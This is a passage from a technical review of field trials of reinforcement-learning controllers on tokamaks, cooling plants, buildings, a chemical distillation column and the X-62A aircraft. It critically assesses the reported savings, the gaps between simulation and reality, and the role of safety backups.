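where eᵢ is the error at step i. In simulation, with three training runs for each version, this greatly reduced the offset in the current and slightly increased the shape error. They report no test of it on TCV.

This form of integral compensation is weaker than a true integral. If the current stays 1 kiloampere too low, the integral of the error keeps growing, and a PID controller's correction grows with it until the offset is gone. The average error stays at 1 kiloampere, so whether the offset disappears depends on what the network has learned to do with that input. Tracey acknowledges in the slides that a learned policy does not guarantee zero steady error when something disturbs the plasma.

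The team did test another change on TCV, a stricter reward that kept rising until the shape error was zero. Each real result below comes from one discharge in which the policy had to hold a simple shape for one second.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Older policy | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

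The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but did not reduce it on TCV. The apparent increase there could be chance, as it is small compared with the accuracy of the reconstruction. Tracey and colleagues suggest it could instead have occurred because the plasma's resistance in that discharge was near the edge of the training range. The error was low at first and grew during the one-second control period, which fits a mismatch whose effects accumulate. They conclude that further reducing the simulated error in this task would bring little benefit, and that work should turn to the reality gap.

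A stricter reward was more useful for the snowflake configuration, where it reduced the error in the X-point positions from 3.66 to 1.74 centimetres on TCV and from 3.46 to 0.27 centimetres in simulation. But on TCV the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. The 1.74 figure covers only the time before control was lost, so it does not show an overall improvement. An operator would probably prefer the less accurate policy if it kept the plasma under control.

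### Pressure and X-points on DIII-D

DIII-D in San Diego is the largest tokamak in the United States. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) replaced its shape controller with a policy that receives raw magnetic measurements and controls 18 coils 4,000 times a second. The machine's separate vertical controller, which runs 20,000 times a second, could stay on as a backup. The policy usually took over late in a discharge to avoid disturbing other scientists' experiments.

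The two generations of policies differed mainly in how the simulator treated pressure. For the first generation, each simulated plasma started at a random temperature and then cooled, because the simulation included no beam heating. For the second, the team took measured temperature and density profiles, multiplied them by a random factor and held them constant during the run.

In one test of the first generation, the policy controlled a plasma for much longer than the one-second runs used in training, and control did not get worse after the team switched off the fast vertical controller partway through. However, the plasma's outer boundary moved much closer to the wall than intended. The plasma's pressure was higher than in the reference case, and the policy produced 15 per cent less total coil current, so the plasma expanded. A policy trained mostly on cooling plasmas may well have learned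 to apply too little field for a hot one. Across these tests, the errors in shape and central position were below 2 centimetres at low pressure and increased with pressure.

The second-generation policies kept the shape within about 1.5 centimetres of its target, and changes in beam power had no visible effect on the error. The likely reason is the new treatment of pressure. But these policies also used a different reference discharge and a larger set of starting plasmas (2,230, against 119 for one of the first-generation policies), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new pressure treatment.

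The remaining error was in the height of the X-point, which was typically about 4 centimetres off target in the last tenth of a second of control in 11 discharges, compared with only 0.4 centimetres horizontally. Because the error recurred, it probably came from the simulator rather than from noise. Subbotin and colleagues point to the current near the plasma's edge, which strongly affects the X-point and which they had not controlled in training.

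Another policy from the same group had to work with missing sensors. Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, switched off a random 30 per cent of the magnetic sensors in each simulated run and changed the target shape every quarter of a second. They tested the policy in two DIII-D discharges with 33 of 114 sensor channels disabled. They also ran it in GSevolve, a second simulator not used in training. The table gives the distance between the X-point and its target.

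| Test | Training simulator | GSevolve | DIII-D | Conventional controller in GSevolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First discharge | 1.03 cm | 2.76 cm | 6.91 cm | 1.04 cm |
| Second discharge, first target | 1.47 cm | 2.50 cm | 2.80 cm | 1.42 cm |
| Second discharge, second target | 2.08 cm | 2.63 cm | 4.15 cm | 2.76 cm |

The average shape error on DIII-D was between 2.6 and 3.4 centimetres, lower than in either simulator. The X-point error was higher on DIII-D than in the simulators in every test, and neither simulator came close to predicting it in the first discharge. Testing in a second simulator is a useful check, but it cannot reveal a fault that both simulators share.

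The conventional controller had a lower shape error than the policy in all three simulated comparisons. Engineers had tuned it for this kind of plasma, and the team did not run it on the machine with the same targets. Policies trained with all sensors working ran only in simulation, so the DIII-D trial shows that this policy could handle missing sensors, but not how much training for missing sensors contributed.

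Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset. Engineers have calibrated the reconstruction software to correct for it, but the policy bypasses that software and infers the X-point's position from the raw readings, as it learned to do in simulation. If this is right, the policy can hold the X-point several centimetres off target while its own inputs look correct. Neither better feedback nor integral compensation would help, because the controller cannot measure the error.

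### Policies trained on models learned from past discharges

Physics simulators describe a plasma's shape fairly well, but its internal behaviour is harder to calculate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 25 neural networks, trained on about 18,000 past DIII-D discharges, as the simulator. The policy had to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre, which affects stability. It adjusted the power and torque of the heating beams, the gas supply and the microwave heating. Each training run used one of the 25 networks, chosen at random.

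The team reports results from one discharge. The rotation broadly followed its targets, but with a steady offset that did not appear in simulations of the same experiment. The networks had learned from smooth rotation profiles calculated after each discharge, while the policy on the machine received noisier real-time estimates. The networks also left out actuator delays. All 25 networks had both faults, so choosing among them at random during training could not prepare the policy for either.

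It is also difficult to tell from a single discharge what the policy caused. Late in the test, the rotation near the centre jumped for no known reason, then returned towards its target without any action by the policy. Some heating equipment malfunctioned during the session. The machine had changed over the decade in which the training data were collected, so even a model that fit those data perfectly might not describe it today.

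Seo and colleagues used a learned model for a more dangerous problem. In a tearing instability, the magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break up, which can lead to a disruption. Their model predicts the plasma's pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. The policy adjusted the total beam power and one feature of the plasma's shape, and conventional controllers carried out its commands. Its reward was

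R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise

where β is the predicted pressure in normalized form, T is the predicted likelihood of tearing and k is a threshold chosen by the designer. The policy therefore earned more for higher pressure, but only while the predicted risk stayed below k.

The team tested three thresholds on DIII-D, with one discharge each. With k at 0.5 and 0.7, the plasma lasted until the planned end of its steady phase. With k at 0.2, which should have been the most cautious setting, a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds. The model had predicted it about 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy commanded lower beam power. But the power was already at the minimum that operators had set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state, and the team had not included this limit in training. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the same problem with safety mechanisms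 missing from simulators. It affected the cautious policy most because that policy commanded lower power most often.

The two successes are encouraging but hard to interpret. In one comparison discharge, a conventional controller held the pressure high, and the plasma tore and disrupted. Another conventional discharge, at lower pressure, was stable. The policy with k at 0.5 had a lower predicted risk than the high-pressure discharge and better overall performance than the low-pressure one. However, the risk figures come from the same model used to train the policy, and no comparison discharge used a conventional controller to follow the policy's changing pressure. A single discharge without tearing could also be luck.

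Later DIII-D experiments, described in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (2025), use a learned predictor differently. When it predicts tearing, a physics-based program steers the microwave heating to prevent it. Engineers can test the predictor and the steering program separately, which should make a failure easier to diagnose than one inside a single large policy.

### Vertical control on EXL-50U

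EXL-50U is a compact tokamak run by the Chinese company ENN. Its PID controller usually holds limited plasmas to within millimetres, but diverted plasmas often oscillate vertically by about 5 centimetres. Xing and colleagues trained a policy to control the plasma's vertical position by adjusting the voltage of one coil circuit.

Their simulator uses linear equations reconstructed from a particular discharge and replaces them every 10 milliseconds as the plasma changes. To check it, they ran the machine's PID controller in simulations of two past discharges. Without corrections, one simulated plasma tended to make large excursions or go out of control, although the real one had stayed under control. The simulated and recorded motions agreed much better after the team multiplied the simulated position by 2.6 for one discharge and 2.3 for the other, and added noise with different settings for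 each.

A correction this large is worrying because multiplying the measured position by 2.3 has the same effect on a feedback loop as raising the controller's gain by that factor, which is more than many loops can tolerate. The team may be right to attribute the mismatch to the measurements and their reconstruction, but they chose the corrections to match the same recordings they then used as evidence of accuracy. Simulating a third discharge with a correction fixed in advance would have tested the accuracy independently.

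The policy received only the plasma's vertical displacement Z, and its reward at each step was the reduction in the size of that displacement:

rₜ = |Zₜ₋₁| − |Zₜ|

Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting displacement minus the final one, so a detour does not increase the total. Discounting favours an early return to the centre. Training used the reconstruction of one discharge and ran for 100,000 steps, equal to ten seconds of plasma.

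The team compared five controllers in a simulation of another discharge, where the plasma had to rise 50 millimetres and return. Integral compensation fed the accumulated position error to the policy as an extra input, used it to correct the policy's voltage, or did both. The error score weights later errors more heavily, so it heavily penalises a lasting offset.

| Controller | Time to settle within 5 mm | Error score | Coil voltage (root mean square) |
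|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.7 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | Never | 96.1 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral compensation | 79 ms | 9.2 | 36.8 V |
| Policy | 10 ms | 14.1 | 24.4 V |
| Policy with integral compensation | 19 ms | 3.1 | 30.3 V |

The integral term is a simple addition, but it reduced the error score by about 90 per cent for LQR and 78 per cent for the policy. Both controllers needed it because the plasma differed from the one used to design them. The comparison with PID is less convincing because the simulated PID controller did not use the machine's actual operating settings. Its integral time was 5 milliseconds, compared with 0.4 milliseconds on the machine.

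On the machine, the policy took over in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma stable in each takeover window. The paper does not make clear whether integral compensation was active. For seven of these discharges, the team compared the last 100 milliseconds under PID with the first 100 under the policy. The average position error was typically 1 to 5 millimetres for both controllers, and the policy used less coil voltage in all seven.

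The policy used less voltage than the PID controller in all seven comparisons, which would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if each controller were equally likely to use less. But the policy always ran second, after 550 milliseconds, and any controller would have used less voltage in that window if the plasmas needed less correction by then. The PID controller was also already accurate to a few millimetres in these discharges, so the comparison does not show that the policy can stop the 5-centimetre oscillations that motivated the work.

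In one discharge tracked over a longer window, the policy held the plasma near the centre for 100 milliseconds while the plasma current was roughly constant. Over the next 100 milliseconds, as the current ramped down, the plasma drifted and oscillated more and more under the same policy. The seven-discharge comparison leaves out this later period. Xing and colleagues attribute the worsening control to the growing difference between the plasma and the one in training. They expect that a policy will need more robust training, or a way to identify the plasma during the discharge, to handle the ramp-down.

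### Short windows and missing comparisons

A takeover window of a tenth of a second is long enough to show that a controller stabilizes a fast instability. In TCV's first demonstration, the vertical instability grew at up to 150 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected displacement would in theory grow more than a millionfold in that time, so a plasma that stays in place must be under active control. But a window this short provides little evidence about slower problems, such as a gradual change in the plasma's resistance or coil currents that slowly approach their limits.

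The number of discharges in a trial limits what it can show about reliability. If a policy completes 11 discharges without losing the plasma, its true failure rate could be as high as 24 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The large JET tokamak in England reduced its disruption rate to below 4 per cent, according to a survey that Xing and colleagues cite. Showing that a policy's failure rate is below 4 per cent would take about 74 discharges without a failure, all under similar conditions.

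Conventional start-up also makes the task easier. In the magnetic-control trials, a conventional controller formed the plasma and the policy took over at a planned moment, so the policy was never tested on start-ups that went wrong. However, some of the TCV policies later made large changes in the plasma's shape, and the first demonstration included a planned reduction of the current before shutdown. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) describes a policy for the Chinese tokamak EAST that takes the plasma through the rise in current and the change from a limited to a diverted shape. So far that policy is for planning discharges in simulation, not for controlling the machine.

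None of these trials assigned controllers to discharges or time windows at random. The TCV team compared new policies with discharges from earlier campaigns, and the EXL-50U team always ran PID first. Randomization need not use more machine time, which is scarce. The EXL-50U team could have chosen by coin toss before each discharge whether the policy or PID controlled the later window. Comparing only those later windows would have separated the effect of the controller from the effect of how long the plasma had been running.

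## Field trials in data centres, buildings and process plant

Cooling equipment tolerates control errors far better than a plasma does. Most of it is stable without active control, a bad command usually takes minutes to do harm, and the previous controller can take over at any time. Learned controllers have therefore run cooling plants for months rather than seconds. The harder problem is measuring the benefit, because the weather and the demand for cooling can change a plant's energy use as much as a new controller does.

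### What a cooling controller sets

In a large building, chillers cool water, pumps circulate it, and fans blow air across the cold pipes. A separate water loop carries the heat from the chillers to cooling towers outdoors. A supervisory controller sets how many chillers, pumps and towers run. It also sets target values, called set-points, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller. Simple feedback loops adjust the equipment to meet them.

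These choices interact. Colder water from the towers takes more power to produce, but it lets the chillers run more efficiently. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a plant where running two chillers used more power than running one when they had to remove about 700 kilowatts of heat, but less at 2,800 kilowatts.

The controller also has to respect many limits. In a data centre, the most important is usually the temperature of the cold aisle, from which the servers draw their air. Others protect the equipment, such as the rule in Luo and colleagues' plant that the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours. That plant's controller had 59 limits on its commands and 24 on the resulting measurements. A program can guarantee that its commands stay within their limits, but it can only predict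 whether the measurements will.

Each building needs its own model because buildings differ in equipment, layout and the heat they receive from sun, people and computers. A building also changes over time. Mineral scale makes a chiller less efficient until someone cleans it, and temperature sensors drift until someone recalibrates them.

### From Google's data centres to two commercial sites

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used neural networks to recommend cooling settings to the operators of Google's data centres. By 2018 a successor system was sending settings directly to the cooling plant. That year Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues at Google described a different approach in *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control*. Their program varied the fans and valves on a server floor within safe ranges for a few hours, learned a simple model from the results, and then used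 model predictive control.

Luo and colleagues worked with Trane, a supplier of building control systems, to adapt the 2018 DeepMind system for two commercial sites. One was a chiller plant on a university campus, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant, so they trained the controller on the plants themselves. General programs for simulating buildings exist, but the work of fitting one to an existing building is hard to justify for a modest energy saving.

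They first tried records of the plant under its existing rules, but because those rules were fixed, many commands hardly varied. A network could predict energy use well while ignoring the commands, and a controller that compares commands cannot use such a model. Driving the robotic fish's tail at only one frequency would have caused a similar problem.

The team exposed the fault with tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, they might switch a chiller off in the model and check whether the predicted energy use changed as it should. These tests, rather than prediction error, became the main criterion for deploying a new model. The team also found that some effects were easier to learn from the new controller's data alone, although they had about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

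Every five minutes, the controller generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 commands. Ten networks predict the energy use and the limited measurements over the next 15 minutes. If μ is the average of their predictions and σ the standard deviation, the controller keeps only the combinations for which

μ(measurement) + σ(measurement) ≤ limit

and normally issues the one with the lowest μ(energy) + σ(energy). It therefore avoids commands on which the networks disagree. In 5 per cent of cases it explores instead, favouring commands with uncertain but promising results. A wasteful five minutes costs little in a cooling plant, but exploration of this kind would be hard to justify on more hazardous equipment.

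A controller that learns from the plant can correct for sensor offsets that a simulator built from design drawings could not include. At one point, the limit on the water supplied to the building was 45 °F (7.2 °C), but the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor. A chiller set to 45 °F would deliver water at 43 °F, so the controller learned to set it to 47 °F. If a technician then recalibrated the chiller's sensor, the same set-point would deliver water 2 °F too warm until the controller relearned the offset.

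The limits took a lot of work to get right. Facility managers can easily recognize a bad situation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. Sometimes no command satisfied all the limits, and the plant had to go back to the rule-based controller. At other times the rule-based controller did something sensible that the limits forbade the new controller to do. The team corrected these problems during the trials and retrained the networks every day, so the results describe a controller that engineers kept improving rather than a fixed policy.

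### How a warm week can create a saving

Suppose a chiller plant uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours on a day that averages 15 °C, and 150 more for every degree above that. Under the old controller, the plant uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours a day during a week that averages 25 °C. Under a new controller that behaves identically, it uses 3,050 a day during the next week, which averages 22 °C. The cooler weather makes the new controller appear to save 13 per cent. If the weeks had come in the opposite order, it would have appeared to waste 15 per cent.

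Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the new controller and Trane's rules, and discarded the first two hours after each change so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's result. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group.

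Alternating days alone would not have been enough. In the example above, if daily temperatures varied independently with a standard deviation of 3 °C, three months of alternate days would still leave a standard error of about 3 per cent of the plant's energy use. Real errors would probably be smaller, because neighbouring days tend to have similar temperatures.

With both precautions, the savings were about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at the other. Trane had tuned its rules before the trials, so the baseline was stronger than at a typical plant. The new controller kept measurements within their limits about as often as the rules did.

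The savings were larger in cool weather and at light loads. When a plant runs near full capacity, nearly all the equipment has to be on, which leaves less to optimize. Both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons, so the saving over a whole year could be smaller, particularly in a hot climate. The team plotted results over time for one site, where the saving grew during the trial. More data, software fixes and autumn weather could each explain the increase, and the team could not separate their effects.

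### Training in a simulator or from records alone

Meta trained its cooling controller in a simulator, a physics model of a data centre that its engineers built from the building's geometry, materials and equipment. Starting from recorded conditions, the training program tried many airflow settings in the simulator, kept those with the best predicted results, and trained the controller to reproduce them. The simulator also let the engineers train for weather that had not yet occurred at the data centre, and for new data centres with no records.

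The policy has set the supply airflow in one pilot region since 2021. Meta reported in 2024 that it had reduced fan energy by an average of 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent, and that temperatures had stayed within their limits. A fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so about 7 per cent less air would save 20 per cent of the energy. The policy may therefore not have moved far from conditions the engineers already knew. Meta doesn't report what saving the simulator had predicted, so the result shows that the policy transferred but not how accurate the simulated score was.

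Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy on a fixed set of records, without a simulator or exploration. The main danger of this method, offline reinforcement learning, is that the critic may overrate commands that never appear in the records. If it does, no new data corrects the mistake, and the policy learns to issue those commands.

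To prevent this, the team trained the policy π to maximize

λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − C(s, π(s))

where Q is the critic's estimate of future reward, a is the command that the old controller issued in state s, and λ sets how much the critic counts. The squared term keeps the policy close to recorded commands. To calculate C, one network predicts how the server room will change over the next step, and another tries to reverse that change. C is large when they disagree, which is a sign that the prediction is unreliable. The paper justifies this by the symmetry of physical laws in time, but heat does not flow backwards, so C is better understood as a consistency check.

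The policy learned from 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms at a commercial data centre in China. It controlled the fan speeds and water valves of the rooms' cooling units, starting with four units and eventually expanding to all 10 or 11. The cold aisles stayed within their 25 °C limit for the more than 2,000 hours the policy was in control during 2024, which rules out frequent failures but not rare ones.

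| | Two Trane sites | Meta pilot | Server rooms in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Trane's tuned rules | The building system's usual airflow setting | A PID controller on each cooling unit |
| Switching | Alternate days | Not reported | Selected periods, plus two consecutive 14-day runs |
| Correction for weather and load | Compared hours with similar temperature and load | Not reported | Chose periods with similar server load and divided cooling energy by server energy |
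| Duration | Three months per site | Since 2021 | Over 2,000 hours |
| Fallback | Automatic or manual return to the rules | Not reported | Not reported |
| Saving | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | 20% of fan energy, 4% of water | 14–21% of the cooling units' energy |

The largest savings in China, 20 and 21 per cent, came from runs in which the policy controlled every unit. Those runs, in October and November, lasted 55 hours in one room and 24 in the other. The team compared them with 14 hours of PID control in May. Dividing by server energy corrects for the load, but not for other changes over those months. The 14-day runs are better evidence, although the policy controlled only four units during them. The policy used less energy than the PID controllers at every level of server load.

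These savings also cover only the cooling units inside the rooms, not the chillers and pumps that supply them. In the larger room, the units' power fell from about 37 to 30 kilowatts, while the servers drew about 600. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves wider, which could shift work to the pumps. In two tests, however, the pump frequency and water temperature hardly changed when the policy took over. The paper does not report the power of the chillers and pumps, and an increase of 7 kilowatts there would cancel the saving.

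Zhan and colleagues compared their method with others on a small test system of 22 servers, because the data centre's operator could not risk overheating. Each method ran for six hours at each of three loads. Two of the other learning methods did poorly at keeping the cold aisle below its temperature limit. The team's policy kept it within the limit throughout and was more efficient than both a PID controller and Google's 2018 predictive method. However, the runs were short, and the team carried out the comparison themselves.

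### Few trials in ordinary buildings

Many simulation studies predict large savings from advanced control of heating and cooling, but there have been few physical trials. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only four earlier peer-reviewed tests of reinforcement learning in homes, lasting 43 days in total. Three of the four used policies trained in a simulator. The longest ran for 30 days in a Swiss research building and saved 26 to 32 per cent of heating energy without reducing comfort. A five-day test in Tennessee reported cost savings of 11 to 21 per cent, but it compared the real house with a simulated baseline, so any error in that simulation affects the reported savings.

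Mulayim and colleagues ran model predictive control and reinforcement learning for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers adjusted a heat pump's thermostat once an hour. Engineers fitted the predictive controller's model by system identification. The learning controller began by imitating recorded operation, then updated its model and priorities every day.

To correct for the weather, the team fitted a line for each controller,

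E = β (T − T₀)

where E is the day's energy use, T is the average outdoor temperature and T₀, about 9.8 °C, is the same for all controllers. The saving is then 1 minus the ratio of the new slope to the old one. On a day 10 degrees colder than T₀, the lines give 52.5 kilowatt-hours for the ordinary thermostat, 42.9 for predictive control and 41.4 for the learned controller.

A controller also scores better under this method if it lets the house get colder. The team therefore repeated the calculation, replacing T with the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature.

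| | Ordinary thermostat | Model predictive control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, corrected for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Saving, also corrected for indoor temperature | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Estimated share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

More than half of the learned controller's saving came from keeping the house cooler, which the occupants could have done by turning down the thermostat. They reported discomfort three times during the month it ran. The difference between reinforcement learning and predictive control was not statistically significant by either method, but the test was too small to show that they are equally good. With the outdoor correction alone, the 95 per cent interval runs from a 25-percentage-point advantage for reinforcement learning to a 20-point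 advantage for predictive control. The learned controller also ran two winters after the others, so changes in the house or its use could have affected the comparison.

Over the month, the learned controller's model drifted until it predicted that sunshine cools the house. The controller still saved energy, probably because the rest of the model was roughly right and a separate rule prevented thermostat settings below 17 °C. Communication faults are a particular risk for a controller that keeps learning. If a command never reaches the thermostat but the program records it as carried out, the model learns from an action that never happened. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setting back from the thermostat before using the data.

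The main practical advantage of reinforcement learning was that it required less engineering work. The team estimates that installing equipment in another house would take about four days with either method, and that the control work would take another five days for predictive control or two for reinforcement learning. They also cite a comparison in a commercial test building, where a form of predictive control saved just over 50 per cent and reinforcement learning saved 48 per cent. Many of the failures there came from communication errors rather than the control methods.

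Another weakness of trials in larger buildings is that many control only some of the rooms and do not explicitly account for heat from the neighbouring ones. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, report that this was true of 46 of 80 published field demonstrations in commercial buildings. The other 34 controlled the whole building.

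In their simulated example, a new controller lets one quarter of a building run cooler during five cold days. The cost of heating that quarter falls from $10.17 to $8.34, an apparent saving of $1.83. But heat leaks in from the other rooms, whose heating cost rises by $1.21, so the building saves only $0.62. When energy prices change slowly, the size of the error relative to the true saving is

α(neighbours) / α(outdoors)

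where each α measures how easily heat passes from the controlled rooms to the neighbouring rooms or to the outdoors. For a room with no outside wall, roof or floor, α(outdoors) is zero and the whole saving is an illusion. Zhan and colleagues avoided this error within their server rooms by counting the energy of all the cooling units, including those still under PID control.

### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

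The longest reported run of a simulator-trained policy on hazardous process equipment took place at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. A distillation column there separates butadiene, a flammable raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at the right level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could upset this balance. The plant's engineers had failed to automate two of the valves with conventional methods, so operators set them by hand.

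Yokogawa (2022), the supplier of the plant's control system, reports that engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained a policy in it by reinforcement learning. They compared its behaviour with past operating data and then with live data, and asked experienced operators whether its commands made sense. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that operators first entered the policy's valve settings by hand. This step gives operators a chance to reject a bad command, but it tests the policy only under their supervision.

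The policy then controlled the two valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and operators could return to normal control if the policy malfunctioned. Several operators phoned during the trial to ask whether they should stop the policy, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not expected. The company says the trial needed essentially no human intervention and that all the product met its specifications.

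After a maintenance shutdown, the trial continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that the plant had formally adopted the policy. The policy had worked through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C, and it used 40 per cent less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control did. That figure excludes the plant's other steam use. The published accounts do not explain how the companies chose the manual periods for comparison, or whether they corrected for weather and production.

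The 2023 announcement cites as evidence of robustness that the same control model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, but the later account says that a new, more stable version, revised using data from the first trial, started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both may be true if the old model still worked and the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, the year of operation mostly tested the revised model, not the one that had gone straight from the simulator to the column. The later account also says that the policy is still in routine use, which is good evidence that the operators find it useful.

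Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several coordinated policies to control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, in Hydrocarbon Engineering, reports that the engineers again trained the policies in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. Cook (2025), in *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant*, reports reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in the use of both steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent in electricity use. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time of the announcement.

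In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM plant control system with built-in AI functions, including support for AI control (Yokogawa, 2026). This should make learned controllers easier to install at the many plants that already use CENTUM. An outside engineer would need the operating data to check the savings announced so far.

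## Flight trials and independent safety limits

A fighter jet leaves far less time to correct a bad command than a cooling plant does, and it cannot stop in the air. The US Air Force has nevertheless let learned policies fly the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, because a separate safety system and a human pilot could take over. The published accounts contain few measurements of how well the policies transferred, so they are more useful as an example of how a safety layer lets engineers try an unproven policy on hazardous equipment.

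### Dogfights over California

The Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses the X-62A to test new flight controls. DARPA, the US military's research agency, chose the aircraft for Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that trains policies for dogfights (close-range air combat).

The first flights took place in December 2022. Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 test flights in 16 days, shared with an Air Force programme on longer-range combat. The opponents were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board. The ACE programme's manager says in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA did not publish which quantities differed or by how much.

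The programme had flown 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The flights therefore tested a changing system rather than one policy 21 times.

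Some changes corrected faults in the training. Early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the programme added one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Shield AI, one of the contractors, writes in *Autonomy for the World* that simulation and flight "do not match one-to-one", and gives the example of a policy that closed in too aggressively before firing its gun. Engineers added a limit on closing speed to the training, and the next flights went better. The fault may have been in the reward rather than the simulator, since the policy could have flown the same way in simulation, where there was no pilot to object.

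The policies also had an easier task than a pilot in combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that they received the opponent's position and motion directly from the opponent, not from sensors. In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HEAT, a policy instead used an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet.

### Missile evasion in Have Remy

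Have Remy, a 2025 project by the Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin, was a more direct test of domain randomization. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin trained dozens of policies to evade missiles in simplified, randomized simulators. The best moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A, in about half a dozen flights. A flight test engineer on the project hoped that the real aircraft's behaviour would lie within the range covered in training. Chen and colleagues' proof about domain randomization depends on much the same assumption.

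The crew took off, chose a policy on a tablet and let it fly the aircraft against a simulated missile. They took back control once the aircraft had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit. Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but one policy banked right and pushed the nose down in order to go left, which lifted the crew out of their seats. This may have been a good way to dodge a missile, and training does not discourage negative g-forces unless the designer penalizes them.

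Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) states that more than 100 test points (planned trials within a flight) demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", but gives no supporting figures. Engineers reproduced the flights in simulation and sent updated policies to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the project alternated between training and flying or did each once. If it alternated, the later policies had already benefited from flight data.

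| | ACE | Have Remy | HAVE HEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 21 by September 2023 | About 6 | 8 |
| Opponent | Simulated, then a crewed F-16 | Simulated missiles | A crewed T-38 |
| Published result | No major issues in the first flights; dogfight results classified | Over 100 test points; mostly expected manoeuvres | 27 intercepts |
| Size of the difference from simulation | Not published | Not published | Not published |
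| Takeovers by the crew | None in the dogfights | Not published | Not published |

Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports the HAVE HEAT figures but not how many intercepts the policy attempted. Have Remy could have produced an unusually clean paired test, because a simulated missile can follow the same rules in the simulator and in flight. Each policy's evasion rates in simulation and in flight, along with the number of safety takeovers, would have shown how well it transferred.

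### A trusted backup with a switching rule

The Air Current reports that the X-62A's own safety system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and passes control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged for the learned policies. The school's chief test pilot says that, as a result, none of these flights was riskier than normal F-16 flying.

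This arrangement closely resembles the Simplex architecture, which Sha (2008) sums up in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* as using simplicity to control complexity. The architecture has a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple one that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. Sha's example from airline service is the Boeing 777, which has complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses rules from the older 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region where the secondary one can keep it stable.

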